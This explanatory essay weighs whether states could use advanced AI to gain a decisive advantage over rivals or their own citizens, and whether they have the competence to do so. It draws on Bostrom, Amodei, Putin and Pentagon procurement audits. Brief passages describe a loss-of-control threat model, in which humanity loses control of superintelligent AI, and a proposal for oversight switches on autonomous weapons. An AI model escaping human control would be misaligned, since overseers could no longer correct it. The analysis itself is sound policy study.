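# Whether governments would gain decisive advantage from advanced AI, and whether they are competent enough to misuse it

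## Decisive advantage and state capacity: the terms of the dispute

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) policy disagree about whether a government could use advanced AI to dominate others. Some argue that a state that obtained advanced AI would use it to dominate other states or its own population (the state-misuse argument). Their usual examples are Russia, China and the United States. Others reply that governments lack the institutional competence to build, adopt or direct advanced AI well enough to do this (the capacity objection). A third group thinks the large private companies now building the technology are the greater danger.

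Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms. "Dominate" can mean anything from ruling the world to keeping an unpopular president in office, and "competent" covers several skills, with governments much better at some than at others.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The most ambitious meaning of domination comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would also be better than people at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. If that happened, a small head start might grow until nobody could overcome it. Bostrom had written in 2005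 that such a process might end in a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. RAND, an American research institute, calls the economic form of this advantage a decisive economic advantage, meaning an early AI lead that reinforces itself until rivals can no longer catch up.

The word "complete" sets a high bar, and Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that being much stronger than an opponent has often not been enough to prevail. The United States fought in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq to change a government or keep its preferred side in power, and on Mateusz's reading it failed in all three, though it was more powerful by every measure. The essay also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where at most a few hundred people live with Stone Age tools. They have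 violently resisted outsiders' attempts at contact, and those attempts have failed.

North Sentinel Island is weaker evidence than it looks, as Mateusz partly concedes. No industrial country would gain anything by subduing it, and the essay's test is whether the stronger party can impose its will without doing unacceptable moral harm. A government that did not care about the harm could presumably take the island within hours. So how large an advantage must be to count as decisive depends partly on the stronger party's scruples.

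Bostrom separated the ability to take over from the willingness to do it. Pimpale requires both in the definition of decisive advantage, arguing that a weapon its owner would never use, even in retaliation, hardly counts as an advantage. In Pimpale's example, a terrorist group might accept an engineered disease that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, but a democracy would not. Bostrom's separation seems more useful for an argument about governments, since people who agree about what a state could do with AI often disagree about what it would want to do.

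Pimpale's other amendment makes decisive advantage easier to achieve. Under it, an actor needs only to keep developing its own technology while stopping everyone else from developing anything stronger, and it will eventually dominate the world. That takes inspectors and credible threats, but perhaps not occupying a country like Afghanistan, so the three lost wars are weaker evidence against an actor's ability to do this than against its ability to govern everyone.

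Nuclear weapons are an obstacle even to the smaller job. A state has second-strike capability if it can retaliate after a nuclear attack. When two rivals both have it, neither gains by striking first, a situation strategists call mutually assured destruction. According to Pimpale, this works only if someone with the authority to order retaliation survives and is willing to give the order, enough weapons survive to carry it out, and the damage is of a kind the attacker minds. An advantage is decisive only if it breaks at least one of these conditions, for instance by disabling every missile submarine at once or shooting down whatever the victim launches. Whether AI could do that is a separate and much more technical question.

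The standard for a decisive advantage also changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, gives the example of a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the winner has to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones.

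### Smaller aims than ruling the world

A government can do a great deal of harm without meeting Bostrom's standard of an advantage large enough for world domination. It might only want to coerce one rival. Mateusz describes two lesser advantages the United States could have over China. It could have enough military strength to be sure of winning a war against the whole BRICS group (the bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), though with sizable losses, or it could have a privileged position in negotiations but still have to compromise. Either advantage would matter enormously to China.

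Writers on AI shift between these meanings. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as Bostrom's idea under other names. That is a fair reading of how large a lead they have in mind, but both also describe bargaining. Amodei proposes that the leading democracies share the benefits of AI with countries that support them, and Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. It matters whether a government that offers terms lacks complete domination or has decided not to use it.

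To entrench its power at home, a government has to overcome its own citizens, courts and officials, who have no nuclear arsenal. It does not need to be ahead of any foreign country to do this, since a model that is a year out of date could still read every message sent in the capital. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a warning by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. A small group could also seize power illegitimately in an AI-enabled coup, relying on AI where it would once have needed many human supporters.

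Success abroad and security at home also do not always go together. Amadori and colleagues remark that a state that won an AI race might not be able to maintain its own internal stability. It matters more for the dispute that a state that cannot dominate others may still be able to repress its own people. Even if missile submarines rule out world domination, they do not protect a dissident living under the regime that owns them.

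### Misuse and loss of control

All of these aims presuppose an AI that does what its owners want, and many researchers doubt that it would. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into doctrines, two of which disagree on this point. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect that the first actor to build superintelligence (AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain) will keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The danger they see is what that actor would choose to do. Holders of the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but they expect humanity to lose control of the system, which would likely lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment.

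Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI they control, while loss of control is harm from an AI that no one controls any longer. The two are connected in practice. Mateusz warns that a race for decisive advantage would tempt both sides to cut corners on safety, which makes loss of control more likely. But someone can worry about one without the other. Mateusz notes that an AI might be able to wreck civilisation without being useful for reliably shifting the world order in one country's favour. The dispute about governments and their competence concerns misuse.

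Amadori and colleagues also describe a replacement doctrine, whose holders expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance between states. They doubt that the technology will be powerful enough to let one state dominate the others. Someone who raises the capacity objection, which is easy to confuse with this doctrine, may expect AI to be as powerful as anyone has predicted but doubt that a government ministry could do much with it.

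### What a state has to be able to do

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. For a new technology, it helps to split this into four abilities, though people often speak of it as one quantity and call a state "strong" or "weak". The four are building the technology, obtaining it from somebody else, adopting it, and directing it towards a goal.

Suppose a national tax office wants better software for handling cases. It has no programmers who could write it, so it buys an excellent product from a private company. Two years later, most of the staff still keep their cases in spreadsheets because the new system does not connect to the old database, nobody had time for the training, and the rules still require a signature on paper. The office was able to buy the software but lacked adoption capacity, which is an organisation's ability to put an available technology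 into practice, including finding the money and reorganising as needed.

Now suppose the staff do accept the software and all use it every day. The minister bought it to catch large-scale evasion, but the ministry judges managers by the number of cases they close, so they use it to get through small, easy cases faster. The minister has still failed to direct how the office uses the technology, even though the office has adopted it.

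With AI, a government can have some of the same abilities and lack others, so an argument about one does not settle the rest. The argument that a government could never train a leading model is about building, and that government might still be able to buy, steal or download one, or pressure the company that has one. Such pressure can achieve a lot through soft nationalisation, which is government control over AI companies through contracts, orders, security rules or part-ownership, without taking them over. The claim that officials would never learn to use AI is about adoption, and it might hold for a welfare ministry but fail for an intelligence agency in the same country. A state that was good at everything except direction would have a great deal of AI at work but not much more control over events than before.

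### Who has the technology at the end of 2026

Companies, not governments, are building advanced AI. They produced more than 90% of the notable frontier models of 2025, according to Fudan University's summary of Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. A frontier developer is a company or other body that trains AI models at or near the best current level, and the leading ones are American. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

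*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese developers are also private companies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* lists the technology giants Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, along with start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and the United States has roughly sixteen times China's AI computing power.

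Most of these Chinese companies give their best models away. They publish the trained parameters, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with enough computers can run the model. Such open-weight models matter a good deal to a government that cannot build its own, and so does how far they lag behind closed models, which developers keep on their own machines. Researchers usually measure the lag in months, by finding when the best closed model performed about as well as the best open model does now. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this for hacking skills in July 2026. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as a closed model from February 2026, and on long simulated attacks as one from November 2025. That puts it four to seven months behind, whereas the institute had found a lag of six to ten months in earlier tests.

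In the latest measurement, from 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, with GLM-5.3 the best of them. For general capability, Epoch AI found on 29 May 2026 that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Later estimates are similar or slightly higher. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, put open models three to six months behind in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours put China's best models six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests.

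Any single estimate of how far open models lag should be treated with caution. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on seventeen tests and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten where they are secret, probably because developers can train towards questions they have seen, deliberately or not. The standings also change quickly. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported on 25 October that this Chinese model, whose developer promised to release its weights on 4 November, had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely followed index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A month later, Tom's Hardware reported the same model at 47 points and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 65, though part of that gap comes from a change in how the firm calculates its index. The article also gives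 a forecast that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make it harder to train rival models on their models' output.

Still, Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models months behind American ones, despite talk of China catching up. But a model that is months behind can do harm. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

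A lead of some months in developing models does not translate directly into the same lead between states. A state's advantage depends on its effective lead, which is how much earlier than its rival it fields a capability, not how much earlier it invents it. Suppose an American agency gets a new model immediately but needs a year to put it to work, while its Chinese counterpart gets an equal model seven months later and needs only three months. The Chinese agency would then be using its model two months before the American one.

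## The case that states would use advanced AI to dominate

A company's lead in AI threatens other countries only if some government is able and willing to use that lead for its own purposes. The state-misuse argument is that at least one government would be. People often make the argument in a sentence or two, but it has four premises, and many critics accept some and reject others.

### The four premises

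1. Advanced AI gives its holder a decisive advantage. Against other countries, this depends on whether a lead in AI could overcome their nuclear deterrents and whatever AI they have themselves.
2. A state can obtain advanced AI. The question is whether a government can get hold of a system that it could not have made.
3. A state can turn the AI it has obtained into usable power. This is where most of the capacity objection applies. The question is whether AI makes up for weak institutions or only helps strong ones, and earlier state technology programmes are some of the best evidence.
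4. Some state that could dominate would do so. The evidence here is mostly how states have behaved when they were far stronger than their rivals, as the United States was when it alone had atomic weapons.

All four premises have to be true of the same state at the same time. If Russia is willing but not able, and the United States is able but not willing, the argument fails for both. Doubts about each premise also compound, so someone who thought each one 70% likely, given the ones before it, should think the conclusion only about 24% likely, though that is still an alarming probability for a catastrophe.

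The first premise is easier to defend if the government wants only to dominate its own people, who probably have no AI as good as its own.

### What AI would do for a ruler

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) gives one of the most detailed versions of the argument. He describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work by itself for weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks that if one country's military owned it and nobody else had anything similar, the contest would be like a war between humans and mice.

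His most interesting claim is that machines would remove a limit on repression. An autocrat today needs people to carry out orders, and there is often a limit to how cruel they are willing to be. In August 1991, for instance, the attempted coup in Moscow collapsed partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament. Such refusals don't always stop a crackdown. In Beijing two years earlier, a general refused to lead his troops against the protesters, and the government sent other units. Still, a ruler has to worry about whether soldiers will obey such an order, and would worry much less with obedient machines.

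Amodei describes four tools, beginning with fully autonomous weapons. Powerful AI might steer millions or billions of armed drones, with a stronger system coordinating them worldwide. He thinks such a swarm could defeat any army, and a government could also use it to follow each of its citizens.

States could also use advanced AI for surveillance. A police force that records a million telephone calls needs an enormous staff to listen to them, whereas an AI could go through the recordings on its own. Amodei expects that a sufficiently powerful system could also break into any computer and make sense of everything it found. The government could then have a list of everyone who disagreed with it, including people who had never said so openly.

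He imagines propaganda delivered by a personal AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions. He thinks much stronger models could essentially brainwash many people, perhaps most. His evidence is that today's models already have a powerful psychological hold on some users, such as those who develop delusions or fall in love with a chatbot. This evidence falls far short of showing that a government could give most of a population the beliefs it wanted.

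The last tool is an AI strategist, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck" after the statesman who unified Germany. It would plan diplomacy, wars and economic policy, and work out how best to use the drones, surveillance and propaganda. If it worked, a ruler could manage with less talented advisers, but somebody would still have to carry out the plans.

AI surveillance is much closer to reality than a swarm of a billion fully autonomous drones. According to Amodei, the Chinese government has already used AI surveillance to help repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. But he acknowledges that most of the drones in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, and nobody has close to a billion of them.

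Amodei argues that other countries' defences, such as their own drones and better cybersecurity, would work only if backed by comparably powerful AI, so the outcome depends on the balance of power in AI. He worries that this balance would not last, because AI that improves itself could let the leader keep widening its lead. He also doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against AI this powerful.

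### Marines and swordsmen

In a second essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. The country of geniuses in this essay is larger, with 100 million members. Ten million could work on military strategy, ten million on weapons research, and another ten million on drone production or intelligence.

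The comparison implies that three years of AI progress could be worth more than four centuries of progress in weapons. Amodei gives a reason to expect a great deal of research, but he does not estimate how quickly factories could turn the results into weapons, which the Marines in the comparison already had.

Three years is also a much longer lead than anyone has in 2026, since the best Chinese and open-weight models are only months behind the leading American ones. The comparison would apply only if the gap grew a lot, either because AI sped up its own development or because companies stopped publishing their best weights. It is a reasonable worry about a possible future.

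### Amodei's order of concern

In January, Amodei also said which actors worried him most, judging them by their access to AI, their existing political power, and any history of repression.

Amodei lists the Chinese Communist Party first because it meets all three criteria. China is second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, and its government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. He says he has no animus toward the country and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

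Democracies that are competitive in AI come second. Undemocratic countries with large data centres are third. Most of these have no company that can train a frontier model, but some host data centres that foreign companies built. A government could seize these and use the AI running there for its own ends. AI companies are last. They have the models, the expertise and in some cases tens or hundreds of millions of users, but they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or at least look very suspicious.

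Amodei ranks democracies above undemocratic countries with data centres, evidently because he gives access to frontier AI more weight than a record of repression, at least once a state has enough access. Someone who gave more weight to the record would reverse the two. He does not say how he weighs the criteria, so the order is his judgement.

He also has a large financial interest in the subject, because he runs Anthropic. The company filed in June 2026 for a share offering that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to the editors' introduction to a Free Press column by the historian Niall Ferguson. It also supplies AI to American intelligence and defence agencies. Its chief executive's first recommendation is to stop selling chips, chip-making equipment and data centres to China, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He ranks his own industry as the least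 worrying of the four groups, though he admits it is "somewhat awkward" for him to discuss it. By June he was writing that neither governments nor companies could safely be given full control of AI.

None of this shows that he is wrong. But his claims about how powerful AI will become need support from people who do not profit when others believe them.

### Why the United States is on the list

The United States scores higher than China on access to AI, and its government already has more military power than any other. But the law restrains what that government can do at home. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of the military for domestic law enforcement. Amodei worries that these protections have worked partly because repression takes many people, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. A drone army might obey an unlawful order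 that professional soldiers would refuse.

The law also has gaps that mattered less before AI. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. The government can already buy data about Americans from private companies and analyse it in bulk, and he wants Congress to end this.

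He still wants democracies to have powerful military AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. He thinks they should use it for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their opponents. He would completely rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. For autonomous weapons, he suggests that a court or legal review panel could control an off switch, or that developers could train the systems to respond to legitimate oversight. That would restore some of the resistance that human soldiers now provide, if the government accepted such a system and did not retrain it.

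In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher recommends assuming that Americans will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and designing a government that could survive it. He warns that if the country automates its military and executive branch without also strengthening its checks and balances, its people may never be free again. Planning for a tyrant seems right even if voters trust the present administration, because the technology will outlast any president.

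Tyler Cowen, an American economist, is more concerned about what the United States would do abroad. His column "How to Lose the AI Arms Race" appeared in The Free Press in March 2026, and *The AI arms race*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, reproduces its ending. He thinks the biggest risk comes from governments, not AI companies: the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He writes that the United States is not always a force for good, giving the Vietnam War as perhaps the least politically controversial example, and that it might behave worse the less it is constrained.

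The Vietnam War is good evidence that a democracy can fight a long and destructive war far from its borders, but weaker evidence for Cowen's point about constraint, because the United States faced a nuclear-armed Soviet rival and a protest movement at home, and it lost. US conduct just after 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons, is a closer test of that point.

Cowen still wants the United States to keep developing AI quickly and to buy it prudently for national security. He also favors some of the suspicion of Washington that the New Left and anti-war libertarians had in the 1960s and 1970s. He concedes that these ideas are not entirely consistent.

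### Why Russia is on the list

Amodei's ranking does not name Russia, but the country features in many discussions of AI and world domination, partly because of what Vladimir Putin told a group of students on 1 September 2017. According to AP's *Putin* (2017), a news report from that day, he said that AI offered colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict, and that whoever led in it would be "the ruler of the world". *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), a policy article, credits him with moving AI from the laboratory to the forefront of international politics.

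Vladimir Putin said that whoever leads in artificial intelligence will rule the world, but he also said that it would be very undesirable for anyone to gain a monopoly and that Russia was prepared to share its knowledge with other countries. Many people remember the first remark as a threat. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, noted that some "more excitable outlets" had reported it as a Russian plan to take over the world. AAP's *Putin* (2017) also reports his prediction that drones would fight future wars and that the side that lost its drones would have to surrender.

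Putin was speaking at an open lesson for the start of the school year, with an expected online audience of more than a million children. In his opening remarks, published in the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017), he told them that some countries had larger populations than Russia, and that some had more effective technology and "administrative tools". He said Russia would have to make great advances to keep its sovereignty, which sounds more like fear of falling behind than an announcement of conquest.

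A government that believes AI will decide who rules the world has a strong reason to want it. Putin signed the Kremlin's *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019), a decree that approved a national strategy running to 2030 and called for federal funding and yearly progress reports to him.

Putin has since changed his mind, at least in public. At a Moscow conference on 26 November 2026, he recalled his old remark and said that the situation had changed radically. *IN BRIEF*, a summary from the Russian state news agency TASS, reports him saying that having even the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority. ПРАЙМ's *Путин рассказал, что необходимо для технологического превосходства* (2026) quotes him at greater length as saying that, to lead, a country must also get people and autonomous systems working well together and reorganise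 its administration, industry and economy around that. This comes very close to saying that the capacity to adopt AI matters more than inventing it.

Putin has an obvious motive for saying that having the best AI is not enough, since Russia does not have it. In the same speech he called AI an increasingly powerful instrument for causing harm, including in military matters, and said that Russia would keep developing its own models. Otherwise, he warned, foreigners might switch off the systems Russia depended on or secretly use them against it.

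The invasion of Ukraine is much stronger evidence that Russia would use advanced AI to dominate than Putin's remarks to schoolchildren, because it leaves little doubt that his government is willing to use force against a neighbour. The case against Russia is weakest on whether it could obtain AI good enough to dominate anyone, and then use it well.

### Repression at home and aggression abroad

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, the American magazine Current Affairs' reply to Amodei's January essay, argues that other countries should ask whether a country is aggressive, because whether it is authoritarian is a fact about its internal politics. It objects that writers who fear China often quickly infer what its government would do to everyone else from how it treats its own people.

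On that question, the magazine argues that the United States is far more dangerous than China. It cites the invasion of Vietnam, the overthrow of foreign governments, the wars after the attacks of September 2001 and, more recently, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threat to take Greenland. It says China has done nothing remotely comparable.

The article also argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma. When one country arms itself for defence, its rivals may think it is preparing to attack and arm themselves too, which seems to confirm the first country's fears. An American race to stay ahead of China could create the hostility used to justify it.

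This criticism is right that autocracy doesn't imply aggression. Many autocracies leave their neighbours alone, and some democracies have fought many wars. Amodei's case for treating China as a threat to other countries needs evidence about its foreign policy, but his ranking is based on its AI and its repression at home.

However, the objection barely weakens the premise that some state would dominate if it could. If the United States is the aggressive power, then the state with the best AI is also willing to use force abroad, which makes the argument stronger, though about a different country. Current Affairs concedes this when it asks whether anyone should trust Washington with such a weapon.

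For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* also defends the original argument with history, arguing that the totalitarian threat is real because the free world barely won twice in the last century. Those conflicts show that a regime can be both repressive and expansionist. But the examples are regimes that became famous for threatening the world, so they provide little evidence about how often repression and expansionism occur together.

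A better reply applies Cowen's point about constraint to China. China built its record of restraint while the United States was much stronger, so we may not be able to infer from it how China would behave with an overwhelming advantage. The record is not entirely peaceful either, since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. Amodei's point about obedience may also apply to foreign wars. A ruler who attacks another country today has to find soldiers and explain their deaths to their families, and an army of drones would reduce both problems.

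The objection also does little to weaken the argument that a government would use AI to dominate its own population, for which its history of repression is the most relevant evidence. Amodei warns that the world could split into several autocratic blocs, none able to conquer the others but each almost impossible for its own people to overthrow. Current Affairs agrees that it would be disturbing if AI entrenched the Chinese government's power, and disputes only that this is a reason for Americans to fear China.

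Finally, a state might try to dominate others even if it had not been aggressive before. Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine" in which the first country with superintelligence could use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme, making its lead permanent. Its leaders might do this because they feared a rival would do the same to them a few months later, even if they didn't want an empire.

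## The case that governments lack the competence

A government could want to use AI to dominate and still be too badly organised to do it. People who raise this objection usually point to one of four weaknesses, which do not all challenge the same part of the argument about state misuse.

Some say that governments cannot build frontier AI, which casts doubt on the premise that a state can obtain it. Others say that governments cannot adopt AI in time or direct it coherently, which casts doubt on the premise that a state can turn it into usable power. A government might also fail to keep its AI secret, and foreign rivals would then copy it before the government gained a decisive advantage over them.

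### Building a frontier model

The usual evidence that governments cannot build AI is their record with ordinary software. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* cites HealthCare.gov, the American health-insurance website, which failed at launch despite years of preparation, and the federal tax authority, which recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems and move off a programming language that private companies have almost abandoned. But the article concedes that government is fairly good at collecting data and running programmes under well-defined rules, such as sending out Social Security cheques. Keeping a file on every citizen is the same kind of work, so this is a large exception for anyone worried about repression.

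Pay is another obstacle. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out at just under $200,000 a year. In June 2025, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few people receive such offers, so the usual pay gap is much smaller, but a government would want to hire some of those few. The Pentagon has appealed to patriotism to compete for them, as Smith reported in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (2026).

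Taking over a company that already has such people might not work either. The blogger jhallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for a few years, calls these organisations "fickle and temperamental beasts" in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The American government would probably use the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War. Presidents have mostly used it to redirect factories and raw materials, and it would be harder to make researchers produce good ideas on order.

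Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, made a broader case against government control in June 2026. He was answering proposals that the US government take a stake in the leading AI companies, including Senator Bernie Sanders's call for 50% public ownership. Thierer argues that people learn which ideas work through markets, because many companies try different ones and most of them fail. Under government control, he says, officials would have to pick the winners, and companies would put their effort into pleasing those officials.

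His main historical case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and fares. In the late 1970s, President Jimmy Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to fix it. Kahn concluded that the established airlines had captured the board so thoroughly that the only remedy was to abolish it, and he helped Congress do so.

The airline case is good evidence that government control can hold an industry back for decades, but it is weaker evidence against misuse of AI. A government that took over a leading AI company would have the company's best model on the first day. The stagnation would come later, possibly after the government had already misused the model.

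Thierer thinks a government that is bad at invention can still misuse AI, because it can be quite good at intimidation. He warns that officials with a stake in AI companies would use that stake to control the models' answers. He points to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

Some people would accept the inefficiency. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that market incentives have already turned both companies away from the public interest.

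### Why organisations are slow to adopt technology

Tyler Cowen's doubts are more about the use of AI than its invention. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2025, he estimated that government, health care, education and non-profit organisations together make up about half of the American economy. He did not expect them to use AI well, and guessed that those that failed to might take 30 years to disappear. Companies that ignore a useful technology lose customers to competitors that use it, but a tax office doesn't face this pressure because taxpayers can't switch to another one.

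Cowen's guess covers schools and hospitals as well as soldiers, so it is a poor guide to the agencies that could dominate anyone. Armies, for example, do face a competitor when they are at war. Cowen presumably sees the difference, since he also thinks the government with the most powerful AI is the biggest danger.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed a more exact account, adoption-capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that adopting a military innovation requires both money and organisational capital, which is an organisation's ability to change how it works. The amount of money required, which he calls financial intensity, depends on the price of each unit and on whether a civilian market shares the cost of development. He judges organisational capital by how much the organisation experiments, how broadly it defines its main task, and how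 old it is, since older organisations tend to collect people who can block a change.

A military innovation can require a lot of money but little organisational change, or the reverse. Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but an army can add them without reorganising much. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, yet some long-established militant groups never adopted it because it did not fit how they already operated.

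Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain had the money and a head start, with the first flat-decked carrier, HMS Argus, in service by 1918. But the Royal Navy was organised around the battleship, and between the wars it mostly treated carrier aircraft as support, used to find the enemy fleet and slow it down. The American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as the main striking force. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers in December 1941, when Britain had no comparable carrier force.

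In his 2018 article *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz expected AI to spread quickly between armed forces if it came mainly from civilian companies, as it now does. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive, but using one is cheap, so for most governments, organising their forces to use AI is harder than paying for it. His theory predicts which governments will succeed at this, not that governments in general will fail. Those that succeed may also misuse the technology, as imperial Japan did with aircraft carriers.

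Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, in *Engines of Power* (2023), object that such theories deal with fairly narrow inventions like the aircraft carrier. They think AI will be more like a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving and is used throughout the economy. On their account, such a technology affects military power broadly but late, because people first have to invent complementary technologies and reorganise their work. Much of the effect also comes indirectly, through a more productive civilian economy.

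Electricity is a historical example of a technology whose larger military effects took decades. Engineers had practical generators by the 1870s, and navies soon used them for searchlights and for lighting inside ships. Later, radio changed how commanders controlled their forces, and factories with electric motors could produce far more weapons once their owners had rearranged the factory floor. By the Second World War, a country's ability to build aircraft depended partly on how much electricity it had for making aluminium.

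If AI follows this pattern, the United States and China should gain most, because they have the largest civilian AI industries, and Russia should gain much less. A chatbot can reach a million desks in a few weeks, whereas electricity needed generators and cables. But much of the delay with electricity came from rearranging factories, and whether AI could do that kind of reorganising itself is a separate question. A government that adopts AI slowly can also still gain an advantage over an opponent that adopts it even more slowly.

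### What the Pentagon has managed

The American armed forces are a good test, because they have more money than any others and publish more about their failures. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 104 of the most expensive weapon programmes, on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. The average major programme is now expected to take just over 12 years from its start to a first usable version. At that pace, a programme that began in 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, would deliver its first usable version about now. The estimated cost of the major programmes in the previous year's portfolio rose by $51.8 billion in a year.

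Even the Pentagon's fast acquisition route, which is supposed to take five years, is often slow. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes on this route started with immature technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes one, for augmented-reality headsets, that made nearly 10,000 units that fell short of what soldiers needed and will go into storage. The Space Force spent over 13 years and more than $7 billion on software to control GPS satellites, then cancelled it in April 2026.

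GAO blames incentives for much of this. Officials hurry to commit their budgets so that no other programme gets the money, and their superiors often judge them by how much they spend rather than what they deliver. This is a failure of direction, as when tax managers used new software to close small cases.

These figures are limited evidence about AI. They leave out classified programmes, which account for a substantial part of military spending, and GAO assesses the Pentagon's information technology separately. Building submarines and missiles also takes longer than installing software.

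Resistance inside the armed services can be as much of an obstacle as procurement. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defence, and her speechwriter Aaron Sherman recall that the Navy had planned an unmanned aircraft to scout and strike from carriers, but turned it into a tanker that refuels other aircraft. They allow that this may have been the wisest course, though many people thought the Navy's culture had got in the way. They also recall that Robert Gates, when he was defence secretary, could not understand why he had so much trouble persuading Air Force leaders that remotely piloted aircraft were part of their future.

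Yet Gates also got tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, and casualties among their occupants were about 75% lower than among those in the older Humvees. A former manager of that programme credited its success to steady support from the top and an almost unlimited budget, and did not think most programmes could have either. But a ruler who feared losing power would probably give both to a project that might keep him in power.

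#### Drones

In August 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. It missed its target, and the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) cites a former official who put the number in the hundreds by the deadline. T. S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, said his team had helped supply hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract (DefenseScoop, 2025). The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025), so outsiders cannot check these figures.

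Hicks and Sherman, who started Replicator, defend it. They point out that officials normally identify needs and choose systems one step after another, which can take one to two years. For Replicator, officials took the steps in parallel and approved the first batch within about four months. Funding was a bigger problem, because Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and did not pass a regular one for 2025. Some of what looks like incompetence in a democracy comes from the checks that make its government less dangerous. China's leaders do not have to wait for an independent legislature, so Replicator is a weaker precedent for China.

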